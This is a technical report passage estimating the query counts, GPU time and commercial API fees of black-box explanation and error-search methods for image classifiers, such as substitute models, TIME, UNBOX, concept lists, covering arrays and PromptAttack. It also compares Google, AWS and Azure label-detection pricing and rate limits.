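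### Checking a substitute with held-out queries

An explainer can measure the substitute's fidelity, which is the share of pictures left out of its training for which it gives the same answer as the classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, querying the classifier on 738 of these pictures is enough to estimate fidelity to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

These 738 queries should count toward the substitute's total. If explaining the classifier directly takes 2,600 queries per list of concepts, a substitute trained on 10,000 answers then uses fewer queries overall from the fifth list instead of the fourth, and one trained on 2,000 answers does so from the second instead of the first.

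Published accuracies are a poor replacement for this check, but they do give a minimum rate of disagreement. On CIFAR100, the original model's accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher than the plain PCBM's, so the two must have disagreed on at least 18.1% of the pictures. The actual figure could be much higher, because two models can also give different wrong answers.

High fidelity on ordinary photographs would not show whether the classifier and the substitute rely on the same features in the snorkel example, since both would output "snorkel" either way. The explainer needs pictures that show the water or the snorkel without the other. It could hide the water, query the classifier, and compare the change in the classifier's output with the change in the substitute's. For all 26 CelebA concepts, with 15 photographs each, this takes the same 780 queries as the short version of direct scoring,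 so the explainer would already have the direct scores and no longer need the substitute's weights for those concepts.

Testing only five concepts takes 150 queries and is a more sensible use of a substitute. If the changes clearly differ between the classifier and the substitute, the explainer can reject the substitute before relying on the other 21 weights. If the changes agree, those weights become more credible, though they are still untested.

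Some problems can also be found without querying the classifier. Tapli and colleagues score a list of concepts by whether each picture activates a few of them strongly rather than many weakly. Lists of relevant concepts scored better than lists of random strings on all three image collections they tested, though only slightly on one of bird species. Schmalwasser and colleagues train a simple model to tell the example pictures of the concepts from the pictures being explained. If the model can do this easily, a concept learned from the examples may not apply to the pictures being explained. They also warn that vision-language models can make systematic labelling mistakes, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together. Unlike random mistakes, which can cancel out over many pictures, these end up in the concept values.

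### Generating more training pictures

A substitute that imitates the classifier poorly can be trained on the classifier's answers for more pictures. *SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generates these extra pictures with the substitute itself. It also discovers its own concepts and shares them across several classifiers that work on the same kind of picture.

SurroCBM compresses each picture into a few numbers from which a decoder can redraw it. Training pushes these numbers to vary independently, so that each might stand for a separate concept. For each classifier, a mask selects the numbers that matter, and a small decision tree predicts the classifier's answer from them. A person then changes one number at a time and looks at the redrawn pictures to find out what that number represents.

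To make the substitute match one classifier more closely, the program picks values for the concepts that matter to that classifier and combines each choice with many random values for the other concepts. The decoder draws an image for each combination, the classifier labels the images, and the substitute trains on those labels. For example, 100 choices with 100 random variations each would take 10,000 queries per classifier. Pan and colleagues don't report how many choices and variations they used or the size of the original training set, so the total number of queries is unknown.

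They measured fidelity on pictures of three handwritten digits, each 0, 1 or 5:

| What the classifier predicts | Fidelity before extra pictures | Fidelity after extra pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Odd or even number | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Whether the last two digits match | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Sum of the digits | 51.6% | 73.2% |

The extra pictures helped most where the substitute was weakest, but the substitute still disagreed with the classifier on about a quarter of the sums. Sending one picture to four classifiers still takes four queries when they share concepts, but sharing did reduce the training needed for new classifiers. When Pan and colleagues kept the concepts fixed and trained only a new mask and tree, fidelity was 92.0% for one new classifier and 67.0% for another.

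Six numbers can describe these very simple pictures of three digits fairly well, but they could hardly describe a coral reef with a diver. The more recent method in *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also discovers its own concepts, but it takes them from the vectors of a trained vision model and uses multimodal language models to name them. This avoids interpreting redrawn pictures, but the final step is again a linear layer, so the objection about matching answers still applies.

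### Learning from predicted labels

*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents TIME, a method that transfers the classifier's answers into an image generator rather than a concept model. TIME edits a photograph so that the classifier labels it differently. It works even when the classifier returns only its predicted label.

For a classifier that separates smiling from non-smiling faces, it works like this:

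1. The classifier labels a collection of face photographs.
2. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, learns new "words" for the general look of the collection. This uses no labels.
3. It learns further words for each class from the photographs that the classifier put in that class.
4. To edit a smiling face, the program converts it into noise using the words for "smiling", then turns the noise back into a picture using the words for "not smiling".
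5. The classifier labels the result. If the label hasn't changed, the program tries again with stronger settings.

The learned words are the substitute model, since they stand for what the classifier's classes look like. Jeanneret and colleagues don't state how many photographs they labelled, but the collection they used, CelebA-HQ, has 30,000, so training took at most that many queries. Each explanation then takes one query for the original photograph, unless its label is already stored, and one for each of up to four attempts.

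Because these explanations still use queries, the break-even formula changes to

training queries / (queries for one direct explanation − queries for one explanation with the substitute)

TIME uses 30,000 queries for training and five more for each photograph, while scoring 26 concepts directly uses 27 queries per photograph. TIME therefore uses fewer queries in total if it explains at least 1,364 photographs (30,000 / (27 − 5), rounded up). The two explanations aren't equivalent, since direct scoring gives 26 numbers and TIME gives a picture that a person has to interpret.

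Computing time is the larger burden for small jobs. One edit takes about 45 seconds, so 100 photographs need about 1.25 GPU-hours if every first attempt works. Two earlier methods that use the classifier's gradients took 62 and 163 seconds per edit.

TIME changed the predicted label for 97.1% of photographs in the smile task and 89.9% in an age task. These figures come from the classifier's own predictions, so an explainer doesn't need separate held-out queries to know whether an edit worked. However, a changed label doesn't show which part of the edit was responsible. In the age task, an automatic face comparison no longer matched about a fifth of the edited faces to the original person. If the photographs labelled "old" also tend to show men, the learned words may include male features that don't affect the classifier.

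The method did worse on street scenes, where a classifier predicts whether a car should stop or drive on. It changed the label for 81.8% of the pictures but often altered the entire scene. Some edits were still informative. In one, removing red lights and adding motion blur changed the label from "stop" to "drive on". To find out which change mattered, the explainer could make each one separately and query the classifier with both pictures.

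Later methods, such as UNBOX and editing by written instruction, rely less on the labelled collection, but they lack the stored answers that make a substitute efficient for producing many explanations.

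## How cost grows with the number of classes and concepts

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, and a list of everyday concepts can easily pass 100. Scoring every concept for every class could therefore produce more than 100,000 scores. The number of queries this takes depends mostly on whether one output from the classifier can be used to score several classes or concepts.

In the formulas below, C is the number of classes, M is the number of concepts on the list, and n is the number of photographs per concept. Any total not credited to a study was calculated for this report.

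### One search per class

UNBOX looks for words that raise the probability of a single target class, so a second class needs a second search. If each search takes T steps, the total without word probes is

queries = C × T

If every search runs to the cap of 1,000 steps, explaining 1,000 classes takes a million generated images, a million queries and two million language-model calls. At the 15 seconds per step that Carnemolla and colleagues report, that is 4,167 hours (174 days) on their two-GPU system, or 8,333 GPU-hours. If every search stopped after the minimum of ten steps, the total would be 10,000 queries and 83 GPU-hours. The real figure is somewhere in between, and the experiments on 30 classes don't show where. The searches are independent, so ten such systems could finish the 1,000-step searches in 417 hours, using the same number of GPU-hours.

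The cost of using Li and colleagues' agent grows in the same way. A typical run costs $0.60 to $1.20, so one run for each of 1,000 classes would cost $600 to $1,200.

### One concept list for every class

With a concept list, extra classes can be free. Tokas and colleagues choose photographs by concept, without regard to the class, so the same original and masked pictures serve every class if the classifier returns full probability vectors:

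queries = 2 × M × n

The 10,300 queries for COCO-Stuff yield 103 × 20 = 2,060 class-concept scores, or five queries per score. The same queries would yield 103,000 scores for a classifier with 1,000 classes. If UNBOX runs to its cap for each class, it passes 10,300 queries during the 11th class.

More scores do give more chances for a large error. With Hoeffding's inequality, scoring 100 concepts for one class to within 0.1 took 1,659 pairs of pictures per concept, at 95% confidence in all the scores together. For 1,000 classes there are 100,000 scores, and the same guarantee takes

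n = 2 ln(4,000,000) / 0.01 ≈ 3,041 pairs

That is 1.8 times as many pairs for 1,000 times as many scores.

The scores that need no extra queries may not answer a customer's question, though. The 50 photographs that best show "blurry" might not contain a single skateboard. The probability of "skateboard" would then be close to zero with or without the blur, and so would the average difference, even if blur matters a lot in photographs of skateboards. To measure each concept in photographs of each class, the explainer needs separate photographs for every combination, and the total becomes 2 × C × M × n queries. For the 20 COCO-Stuff classes, that is 206,000 queries instead of 10,300.

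### When answers cover only some classes

Top-k output also brings the number of classes back in. With a top-five list, one pair of answers gives an exact difference for at most five classes. If the explainer wants 50 exact differences for every class and concept, the total for more than five classes lies between

2 × M × n × C / 5 and 2 × M × n × C

For 20 classes and 103 concepts, the range is 41,200 to 206,000 queries. The lower figure assumes that the same five classes appear in both lists and that all five are still needed. The higher figure assumes that each photograph is useful for only one class. Finding photographs for which the target class appears in both lists may take more queries, because the lists aren't available to the explainer in advance.

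Separate yes/no classifiers always lead to the higher figure. If a company sells one service that detects smiling and another that detects hats, each must receive every original and masked photograph. The CelebA experiment works this way if the classes "attractive" and "male" come from separate networks. Its 5,200 queries then produce 52 scores, or 100 queries per score, compared with five on COCO-Stuff. The same photographs and masks can still be reused for each classifier.

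### Two ways to reuse answers

Concepts can share originals, as they did when Tokas and colleagues calculated the COCO-Stuff ground truth. If an average photograph serves s concepts, the total is

queries = M × n × (1 + 1/s)

With s = 4, the 103 concepts take about 6,440 queries instead of 10,300. The saving cannot exceed half, because every concept still needs its own masked picture.

Reusing outputs from earlier searches could also make later ones more efficient. UNBOX reads the target class's probability from each output and ignores the other 999. A search for "snorkel" might test pictures of boats and reefs, and one of them might get a probability of 0.3 for "catamaran". If the program had stored all 1,000 probabilities, the catamaran search could start from the prompt for that picture instead of from a random object.

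Reusing stored answers across classes is untested for UNBOX. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 100 classes need full searches of 1,000 steps, and the stored answers shorten the other 900 searches to 100 steps each. The total would fall from a million queries to 190,000. The saving could be much smaller, because a search soon concentrates on pictures that resemble its own target, and those reveal little about unrelated classes. Each search also has to reach ten successes in a row before it stops, so 1,000 classes need at least 10,000 new pictures unless stored pictures count towards the ten.

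### Combinations of concepts

Finding concepts that can replace each other or matter only together means testing them in combination. A list of M concepts has M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and scoring each pair on n photographs takes

queries = M × (M − 1) × n

Testing all 5,253 pairs of the 103 COCO-Stuff concepts takes 525,300 queries, 51 times as many as testing each concept alone. Testing every combination of M concepts requires 2^M versions of each photograph. With 50 photographs, this takes 51,200 queries for 10 concepts and about 52 million for 20.

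Software testers face the same problem when a program has many settings, and they often use covering arrays. A pairwise covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings appears at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes covering arrays as the most common type of test set in the field and lists tools that build them, such as ACTS and PICT.

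Suppose a picture has six properties, such as weather, colour and viewpoint, with five possible values each. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but 25 are enough to cover every pair:

1. Number the values of each property from 0 to 4.
2. Write down all 25 pairs of numbers a and b between 0 and 4.
3. For each pair, set the six properties to a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, keeping only the remainder after division by 5.

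For a = 1 and b = 2, the result is 1, 2, 3, 0, 2, 4. Any two of the six numbers determine a and b, so no two rows share the same values for the same two properties. The 25 rows therefore include all 25 pairs of values for any two properties, which fewer rows could not do.

The number of tests also grows slowly as properties are added. Even when combinations are drawn at random, 146 tests are enough to leave an average of less than one pair uncovered with six properties, and 263 are enough with sixty.

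By the same calculation, 35 random combinations would be enough for 103 concepts that are each present or absent. However, each combination would require a picture containing about half of the concepts. Covering arrays are better suited to a few properties with several values each than to a long list of objects.

### PromptAttack

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, combined covering arrays with generated images. Their method, PromptAttack, looks for kinds of pictures that a classifier often gets wrong, such as minivans of a certain colour in certain weather. It works as follows:

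1. A person chooses the properties and their possible values.
2. A program selects combinations that cover every set of three values.
3. A template turns each combination into a prompt, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest".
4. Stable Diffusion draws 16 images per prompt.
5. The classifier returns its probabilities for each image.
6. The program ranks the combinations by the median probability of the correct class, or of a particular wrong class.

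For minivans, the five properties had 4, 4, 13, 6 and 15 values, which makes 18,720 combinations. The program selected 1,230 of them, which reduced the number of images needed from 299,520 to 19,680. The three longest lists require at least 15 × 13 × 6 = 1,170 combinations, so 1,230 is close to the best possible. Shortening the longest list therefore saves the most. With 5 backgrounds instead of 15, the minimum would be 13 × 6 × 5 = 390.

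Metzen and colleagues used the same images to look for confusion with 11 other vehicle classes and to test five classifiers. In these tests they used each answer for several classes, although the images came from a fixed plan, not a search. Testing five classifiers takes 98,400 queries. At the invented prices from the first section, the images would cost $196.80 once and the queries $19.68 per classifier. Every image shows a minivan, so looking for errors on fire engines would take a new set.

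The first controlled experiment tested whether detailed prompts produce rare kinds of pictures. The researchers combined five colours, five backgrounds and four types of car into 100 groups. They generated 40,000 images with prompts that named the group and 40,000 with the prompt "An image of a car," then used CLIP to estimate each image's group. Every group made up at least 0.5% of the images from detailed prompts (an even split would be 1%), but the rarest group made up less than 0.01% of the images from the plain prompt. At that rate, collecting 16 images of the rarest group would take more than 160,000 plain-prompt images on average, while 1,600 detailed prompts would give 16 for every group.

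In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately altered a CLIP-based classifier so that it tended to mistake one kind of car, such as a red van in a forest, for a truck. They did this for 20 combinations and checked how high PromptAttack ranked the faulty group. With 16 or more images per group, the ranking was very close to the best it reached. The version of Stable Diffusion mattered a lot, because newer versions often applied the colour to the background instead of the car. Five drawing steps per image worked about as well as more, which would save computing time but no queries.

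Both experiments covered all 100 groups, so they support the prompts and the sample size of 16 but don't show how many errors a covering array would miss.

**ImageNet classifiers.** The clearest finding involved images of an orange minivan in a snowy forest. VGG16, an older network, classified 25% of these images as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. A vision transformer made the mistake in 300 of 1,000 images, but not when the researchers changed only one property of an ordinary minivan picture. It took at least three properties to account for most of the variation in the snowplow probability, so scores for single concepts or pairs would not have described this error well.

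The classifiers made the mistake on six to eight of 16 real photographs that matched the description. ConvNeXt-B was wrong on six, a far higher rate than on generated images. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a low error rate on generated images is weak evidence that a classifier is safe.

In a second experiment, on pictures of people, one network scored "ape" above the class for humans in up to 25% of images of some groups, such as old African men with long hair. The experiment compared only those two classes, so the network's top label may have been neither.

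Sixteen images are enough to rank combinations but too few to measure an error rate. If the classifier gets 4 of 16 wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 52%. The highest-ranked of 1,230 combinations will also look worse than they are, because some reached the top by chance. Metzen and colleagues generated 400 to 1,000 images for the combinations they examined more closely. An explainer's budget should include such follow-up tests and some time for looking at the pictures, because if the generator draws something that isn't a minivan, the classifier may be right to reject it.

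### What covering arrays miss

*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, notes that this kind of testing assumes most failures involve only a few factors. A pairwise array covers every pair of values but leaves the values of the other factors to chance. In the example with six properties, the 25 combinations include all 375 pairs of values but only 500 of the 2,500 triples, so an error that requires three particular values has a one-in-five chance of appearing in the tests. If a combination fails, any of its 15 pairs could be responsible, so finding the cause takes more queries.

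The guarantee also depends on how the explainer divides a picture into properties. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests that alter both an image and a question about it. In the minivan example, merging weather and background would give one property with 6 × 15 = 90 values, such as "snowy forest". Covering every pairing of these values with the 13 colours would then take at least 1,170 combinations, as many as covering triples did before.

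*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) applied two-, three- and four-way selection to an object detector and found that the results did not reproduce the developer's quality figures. One likely reason is that a covering array gives rare and common combinations similar weight, while a developer's average mostly reflects common ones. Such an array is therefore a poor way to estimate average accuracy, but the mismatch is only weak evidence about how well it finds errors.

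Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, tested ways of finding a classifier's errors. They described pictures of dogs by weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint, which gave 1,032 combinations after they removed impossible ones such as sunshine at night. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on all of them took about 200 GPU-hours. They then compared ways of choosing which combinations to test first, and found that covering arrays did little better than random choice.

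Bayesian optimisation did much better. It fits a simple model to the measured accuracies, predicts which untested combination is likely to be worst, tests it and updates the model. It found all 103 worst combinations after about 300 tests, or roughly 58 GPU-hours. Random choice would need 1,023 tests on average to find them all.

The comparison may be a little unfair to covering arrays. One set in the study is labelled "3-wise" and has 61 combinations, but the eight colours, seven locations and four kinds of weather alone form around 200 possible triples. The set is too small to cover them all, so it probably covered only pairs.

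The dog classifier may also have been easier to predict than the minivan classifiers. With few measurements, Lasso gave the best predictions, and here it adds up a separate effect for each value. This suggests that individual values explained much of the dog classifier's errors, whereas the snowplow error depended on a combination of values.

Bayesian optimisation picks each test based on earlier answers, so another classifier or class needs a new search and perhaps new pictures. A covering array is fixed in advance, so its images can be stored and reused on any number of classifiers. Bayesian optimisation is probably better for one expensive audit, but a covering array may use fewer resources for regular audits of many classifiers, even if it finds fewer errors per query.

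### The growth rules side by side

The table assumes 1,000 steps per UNBOX search, 103 concepts, 50 photographs per concept or pair, and a substitute model trained on 10,000 answers. For PromptAttack, it assumes 1,230 combinations with 16 images each, as in the minivan experiment.

| Design | Queries | 1 class | 20 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBOX search | C × T | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1 million |
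| Concept list, full probability vector | 2Mn | 10,300 | 10,300 | 10,300 |
| Same, all concepts share the originals | (M + 1)n | 5,200 | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Concept list, top-five output | 2MnC/5 to 2MnC | 10,300 | 41,200 to 206,000 | 2.06 to 10.3 million |
| Concept list, separate yes/no classifiers | 2MnC | 10,300 | 206,000 | 10.3 million |
| All pairs of concepts, full probability vector | M(M − 1)n | 525,300 | 525,300 | 525,300 |
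| All combinations of concepts, full probability vector | 2^M × n | 5 × 10³² | 5 × 10³² | 5 × 10³² |
| PromptAttack | C × combinations × images | 19,680 | 393,600 | 19.7 million |
| Substitute model, full probability vector | training answers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 or more |

The last row probably underestimates how many answers the substitute would need to imitate a classifier with 1,000 classes well. Ten thousand training pictures would include only about ten per class.

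### How many concepts people can use

A longer list of concepts requires more queries, but people may not be able to use the extra scores. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked which ones were present. A program used their marks to calculate a score for each of four classes, and the participants then guessed which class the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures per class instead of concepts.

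| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants took almost three times as long with 32 concepts as with 8, and their predictions didn't improve, assuming they chose the class with the highest score. At 100 queries per concept, the 24 extra concepts would require 2,400 more queries.

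But the study used only photographs for which the explanation gave the right answer when all concepts were marked correctly. This removed an advantage of longer concept lists, which can explain more of a model's predictions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked participants to choose between explanations of different lengths, and told them how many of the model's predictions each one explained. Of the participants, 28% preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers recommend using at most 32 concepts. They based this limit on these preferences and on the falling recognition rate, since nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers note that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations.

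The limit applies to what people read, so an explainer can score a longer list and show only the top. Scoring every concept in the COCO-Stuff list on 15 photographs, then the top 16 on 35 more each, takes 3,090 + 1,120 = 4,210 queries instead of 10,300.

The explainer can drop some concepts before making any queries. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple models to recognise the concepts in Broden, the collection from which the COCO-Stuff list comes. On a scale where 100% is perfect, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes the concepts are supposed to explain. They argue that a classifier is unlikely to use a concept that is harder to recognise than the class. The check runs on the explainer's own computer, and each concept it removes saves up to 100 queries.

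A short list also makes it practical to test pairs of concepts. Sixteen concepts form 120 pairs, which take 12,000 queries instead of 525,300. However, choosing the 16 by their individual scores has a serious drawback. Concepts that can replace each other, such as water and a diver's mask, have low individual scores, so the explainer will drop them before testing the pair.

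## What commercial services charge, allow and return

Testing all 120 pairs from a list of 16 concepts takes 12,000 queries. At the list prices of three large commercial services, these queries would cost $12 to $18, less than renting the graphics processors for a single long UNBOX search. For many explanations, the price of queries is a smaller obstacle than the lack of results for most classes.

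### Price lists

Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft's Azure image analysis all sell label detection. A customer sends a picture, and the service returns the names of things in it, such as "water" or "person". The table gives the prices per 1,000 images.

| Service | First price tier | Larger monthly volumes | Free allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | $1.50 (September 2025) | $1.00 above 5 million (September 2025) | 1,000 images a month (October 2026) |
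| Amazon Rekognition | $1.00 (July 2026) | $0.80 above 1 million, $0.60 above 5 million, $0.25 above 35 million (July 2026) | 1,000 images a month for an account's first 12 months (July 2026) |
| Azure image analysis | $1.00 (2026) | 20% less above 1 million, in China (July 2026) | 5,000 images a month (2026) |

The Google prices come from Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision 价格*, the Chinese edition of its price list. Steininger's *Best Image Recognition APIs in 2026* reports the same $1.50 as of October 2026. The Rekognition prices come from *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The Azure price is less certain because it comes from Eden AI, a company that offers access to many such services. For customers in China, Microsoft's *Azure AI Services* lists ¥6.36 per 1,000 images.

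All three companies charge for each type of analysis separately. According to Microsoft's *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools*, a call for tags, faces and adult content counts as three transactions. An explainer should therefore request only labels. On Rekognition, adding image properties such as the dominant colours raises the price from $1.00 to $1.75 per 1,000 images.

These prices have changed little. In 2018, Clarifai, another image recognition company, charged $2.40 per 1,000 images. In 2020, Google charged $1.50, Microsoft $1.00 and the Chinese service Face++ $0.50. Rekognition's first tier already cost $1.00 in November 2021, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021). The free allowance was then 5,000 images a month. Eden AI still listed that number in 2026, so it is worth checking the provider's own page before planning a study around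 free queries.

New customers can also get credits. Google Cloud's *Vision AI* offers up to $300, AWS offers up to $200, and Microsoft offers $200 to spend within 30 days. At the prices above, each full credit would pay for about 200,000 queries.

Microsoft will retire Azure image analysis on 25 September 2028, after which calls will fail, and it advised customers to plan their move by September 2026. For some uses it recommends SigLIP, the encoder that Hide and Seek uses to find concepts in photographs. A customer who ran SigLIP on their own computer would have its weights and all its scores, and would no longer pay for each query. Google Cloud's list of retired Vision features, as updated in February 2026, did not include label detection.

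### Three bills

The table lists the cost of a 1,000-step UNBOX search for one class, the list of 103 COCO-Stuff concepts, and a substitute model trained on 162,770 answers. The UNBOX search appears three times, with different numbers of word probes. Query prices are list prices, with no free allowances or credits deducted.

The last two columns are alternatives, since the explainer can either rent GPUs or pay other companies to generate the images and run the language model. The calculation assumes $3 per GPU-hour and, as in the first section's invented example, 1 cent for each generated image and each language-model call.

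| Job | Queries | Google | Rekognition or Azure | Rented GPUs | Hosted images and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBOX, no word probes | 1,000 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $25.00 | $30.00 |
| UNBOX, 610 word probes | 1,610 | $2.42 | $1.61 | $25.51 | $36.10 |
| UNBOX, 20 word probes in every step | 21,000 | $31.50 | $21.00 | $41.67 | $230.00 |
| List of 103 concepts | 10,300 | $15.45 | $10.30 | under $1 | none |
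| Substitute model | 162,770 | $244.16 | $162.77 | under $1 | none |

Each word probe adds half a second of GPU time, as assumed earlier. The GPU costs for the last two jobs are based on Tokas and colleagues' timings for CelebA, scaled up from 26 concepts to 103.

Without word probes, the UNBOX search costs far more in computing than in queries. Its 8.3 GPU-hours cost about $25 at the assumed $3 an hour, while the 1,000 queries cost $1.50 at Google. Computing would remain the larger expense at any price above 18 cents per GPU-hour. Even without the GPU that runs the language model, image generation would cost $12.50, about eight times as much as the queries. Google's free allowance would cover all the queries if the customer used label detection for nothing else that month.

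With 20 word probes in every step, the GPU and query costs are much closer. If the probes fit into a step's usual 15 seconds, the GPUs still cost $25.00, less than Google's $31.50 charge for the queries. If each probe adds half a second, the GPUs cost $41.67 and are again the larger expense. With hosted images, generation is clearly the larger expense, because a picture costs more than a Google query whenever its price is above 0.15 cents.

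Queries make up nearly the whole cost of the concept list and the substitute model, since both use existing photographs. The substitute also needs a vector for each picture, which an explainer without a graphics processor can buy from Google or Microsoft for $0.10 per 1,000 pictures, or $16.28 for the full collection. Training the substitute on only 10,000 pictures would save much more than that, by reducing the cost of queries to between $10 and $15.

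At the same prices, some other methods seem expensive for what they produce. Explaining one photograph with RISE takes around 8,000 queries and costs $8 to $12, while testing 26 concepts on it takes 27 queries and costs 3 to 4 cents. Measuring 100 concepts with the Hoeffding guarantee from earlier takes 331,800 queries and would cost $332 to $498. That is a lot for one list, but it might be acceptable for a classifier used for important decisions.

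Li and colleagues' agent would have the largest gap between the cost of a run and the fees for querying a commercial service. A full run costs about $3, but one of its tools scores all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures, which would cost $1,224 on Rekognition and about $1,920 on Google.

Volume discounts matter only for very large studies. PromptAttack's design needs 19.68 million queries for 1,000 classes, which would cost about $13,000 on Rekognition if they were all sent in one month, or $22,180 on Google. Generating the images at 1 cent each would cost $196,800.

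### What the answers leave out

At the query prices above, all three services return a list of labels with confidence scores instead of a full probability vector. Google Cloud's label detection recognised more than 10,000 things in 2017, according to its *Vision release notes*, and Microsoft's tags cover more than 2,000, but each answer contains only a few of the possible labels.

With a top-five list, scoring all 20 COCO-Stuff classes takes 41,200 to 206,000 queries instead of 10,300, which raises the bill at Rekognition from $10.30 to between $41.20 and $206.00. Explaining only one label doesn't require paying for all 20, but that label should then appear in all 50 photographs for each concept.

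UNBOX has a more basic problem, because it has no score to compare while the target label is missing from the list. It could record a zero, but then every step would be "flat" until a picture happened to bring the label onto the list.

To estimate how long that could take, suppose each answer contains ten labels, spread evenly over 10,000 possible ones. A given label then appears in one answer out of 1,000 on average, and there is a 37% chance that it never appears in a search of 1,000 unrelated pictures. With 2,000 possible labels, the chance is below 1%. Real labels are far from evenly spread, so "water" would appear almost immediately and "snorkel" much later, if at all.

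Rounding causes a similar loss even when the label is present. If a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, scores below 0.005 become 0.00, and scores from 0.005 up to 0.015 become 0.01. UNBOX's intensity signal measures the distance to 0.01, so the range in which it guides the search shrinks to two values. A prompt that raises the score from 0.001 to 0.004 has made good progress, but the program can't detect it.

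Rounding affects concept scores much less. Rounding to two decimals changes the difference between two pictures by at most 0.01. If these errors vary independently, they mostly cancel over 50 pairs and typically change the average by less than 0.001. Rounding is therefore a reason to prefer concept lists to searches, at least for concepts that appear in photographs with high scores.

UNBOX's stopping rule of ten successes in a row would also need to change. A labelling service can give the same picture many correct labels, and a general one such as "water" may rank above "snorkel" nearly every time. The search would then continue to the cap of 1,000 steps even if every picture showed a snorkel. Counting a success whenever the target label appears anywhere among the returned labels would avoid this.

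A customer of a labelling service can also avoid the random start, because the labels have names. The customer can use photographs that already receive the label "snorkel", or generate images from the word, and then remove the water or the diver. The score starts high enough to fall. This omits the part of UNBOX that finds a class without knowing its name, which a customer who has read the label doesn't need.

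The scores a service returns may not be probabilities. Probabilities across all classes add up to one, so if adding a boat to an image raises the probability of "catamaran", it must lower the probability of other classes. Google's confidence scores didn't add up to one when Ilyas and colleagues studied them. If each label is scored independently, adding a boat needn't lower the score for "snorkel". Two services could therefore give different concept scores for the boat even if they had learned the same things about snorkels.

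### Waiting times

As of August 2026, Google Cloud allows 1,800 images a minute for label detection by default. Microsoft's *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools API Frequently Asked Questions* gives a limit of 20 transactions a second for paying customers and 20 a minute on the free tier. The table shows the shortest possible waiting times for a prepared set of images.

| Queries | Google, paid | Azure, paid | Azure, free allowance only | Google, free allowance only |
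|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 (26 CelebA concepts) | 1.4 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 2.2 hours | third month |
| 10,300 (103 concepts) | 5.7 minutes | 8.6 minutes | third month | 11th month |
| 162,770 (substitute model) | 1.5 hours | 2.3 hours | 33rd month | 163rd month |

For paying customers, the connection may slow the queries more than the limits do. If each answer takes half a second and the program waits for it before sending the next picture, 10,300 queries take 86 minutes. The program can reach the times in the table only by sending several pictures at once.

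The free monthly allowances are much stricter than the rate limits. At Azure's 20 queries a minute, 10,300 queries would take under nine hours, but the free allowance of 5,000 a month stretches the study into a third month. Using only Google's free queries would save $13.95 over finishing in the first month, but the study would last into the 11th month, and Google could replace its model in the meantime.

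An UNBOX search without word probes sends four queries a minute, which is a fifth of Azure's free limit and a tiny fraction of Google's. With 20 word probes, each step sends 21 queries, which Azure's free tier would take 63 seconds to accept. At that rate, a full search would take at least 17.5 hours instead of about four, but the monthly allowance would run out after 238 steps, before the search finished.

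Google also limits a normal request to 16 images and a request for later processing to 2,000. It processes up to 8,000 images from these later-processing requests at a time and queues the rest. The 103-concept study would fit into six requests for later processing, and the substitute model's training images would fit into 82.

Normal batches reduce the number of requests but don't raise the label-detection limit, because that limit is on the number of images. A request can be at most 10 MB, and converting an image to text for sending makes it about 37% larger, so 16 images fit only if they average less than about 0.45 MB each. Larger images have to be stored online, with the request containing only their addresses.

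Batches help a search little because it can't prepare its pictures in advance. It can send together only the word probes from one step, since their pictures don't depend on one another. Twenty such probes need two normal requests.

Customers can apply to Google to raise its default limits, and Microsoft will consider allowing 50 transactions a second or more for customers who give a brief business reason. At 50 a second, the substitute's 162,770 queries would take 54 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

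### Classifiers billed by the hour

Some customers train their own classifier on a provider's servers. A manufacturer might upload labelled photographs of machine parts to Rekognition Custom Labels and then use the trained classifier on an assembly line. As of July 2026, AWS charges $1 per training hour and $4 for every hour that the classifier is available, whether or not it receives any pictures.

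Billing by machine time changes which methods are cheap. In one of AWS's pricing examples, a customer classifies 440,000 images a day in about 44 hours of machine time, or 10,000 images per hour. At that speed, 1,000 images cost $0.40, less than half the price of ordinary label detection. The 10,300 queries for a concept list would take about an hour and cost $4.12, and the substitute's 162,770 queries would take 16.3 hours and cost $65.11.

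A long UNBOX search makes only 1,000 queries but needs the classifier for about 4.2 hours, which costs $16.67. Each query costs 42 times as much as one in the concept list because the classifier is idle most of the time, until the next prompt arrives. Word probes would add no cost if they fit into the 15 seconds each query already takes.

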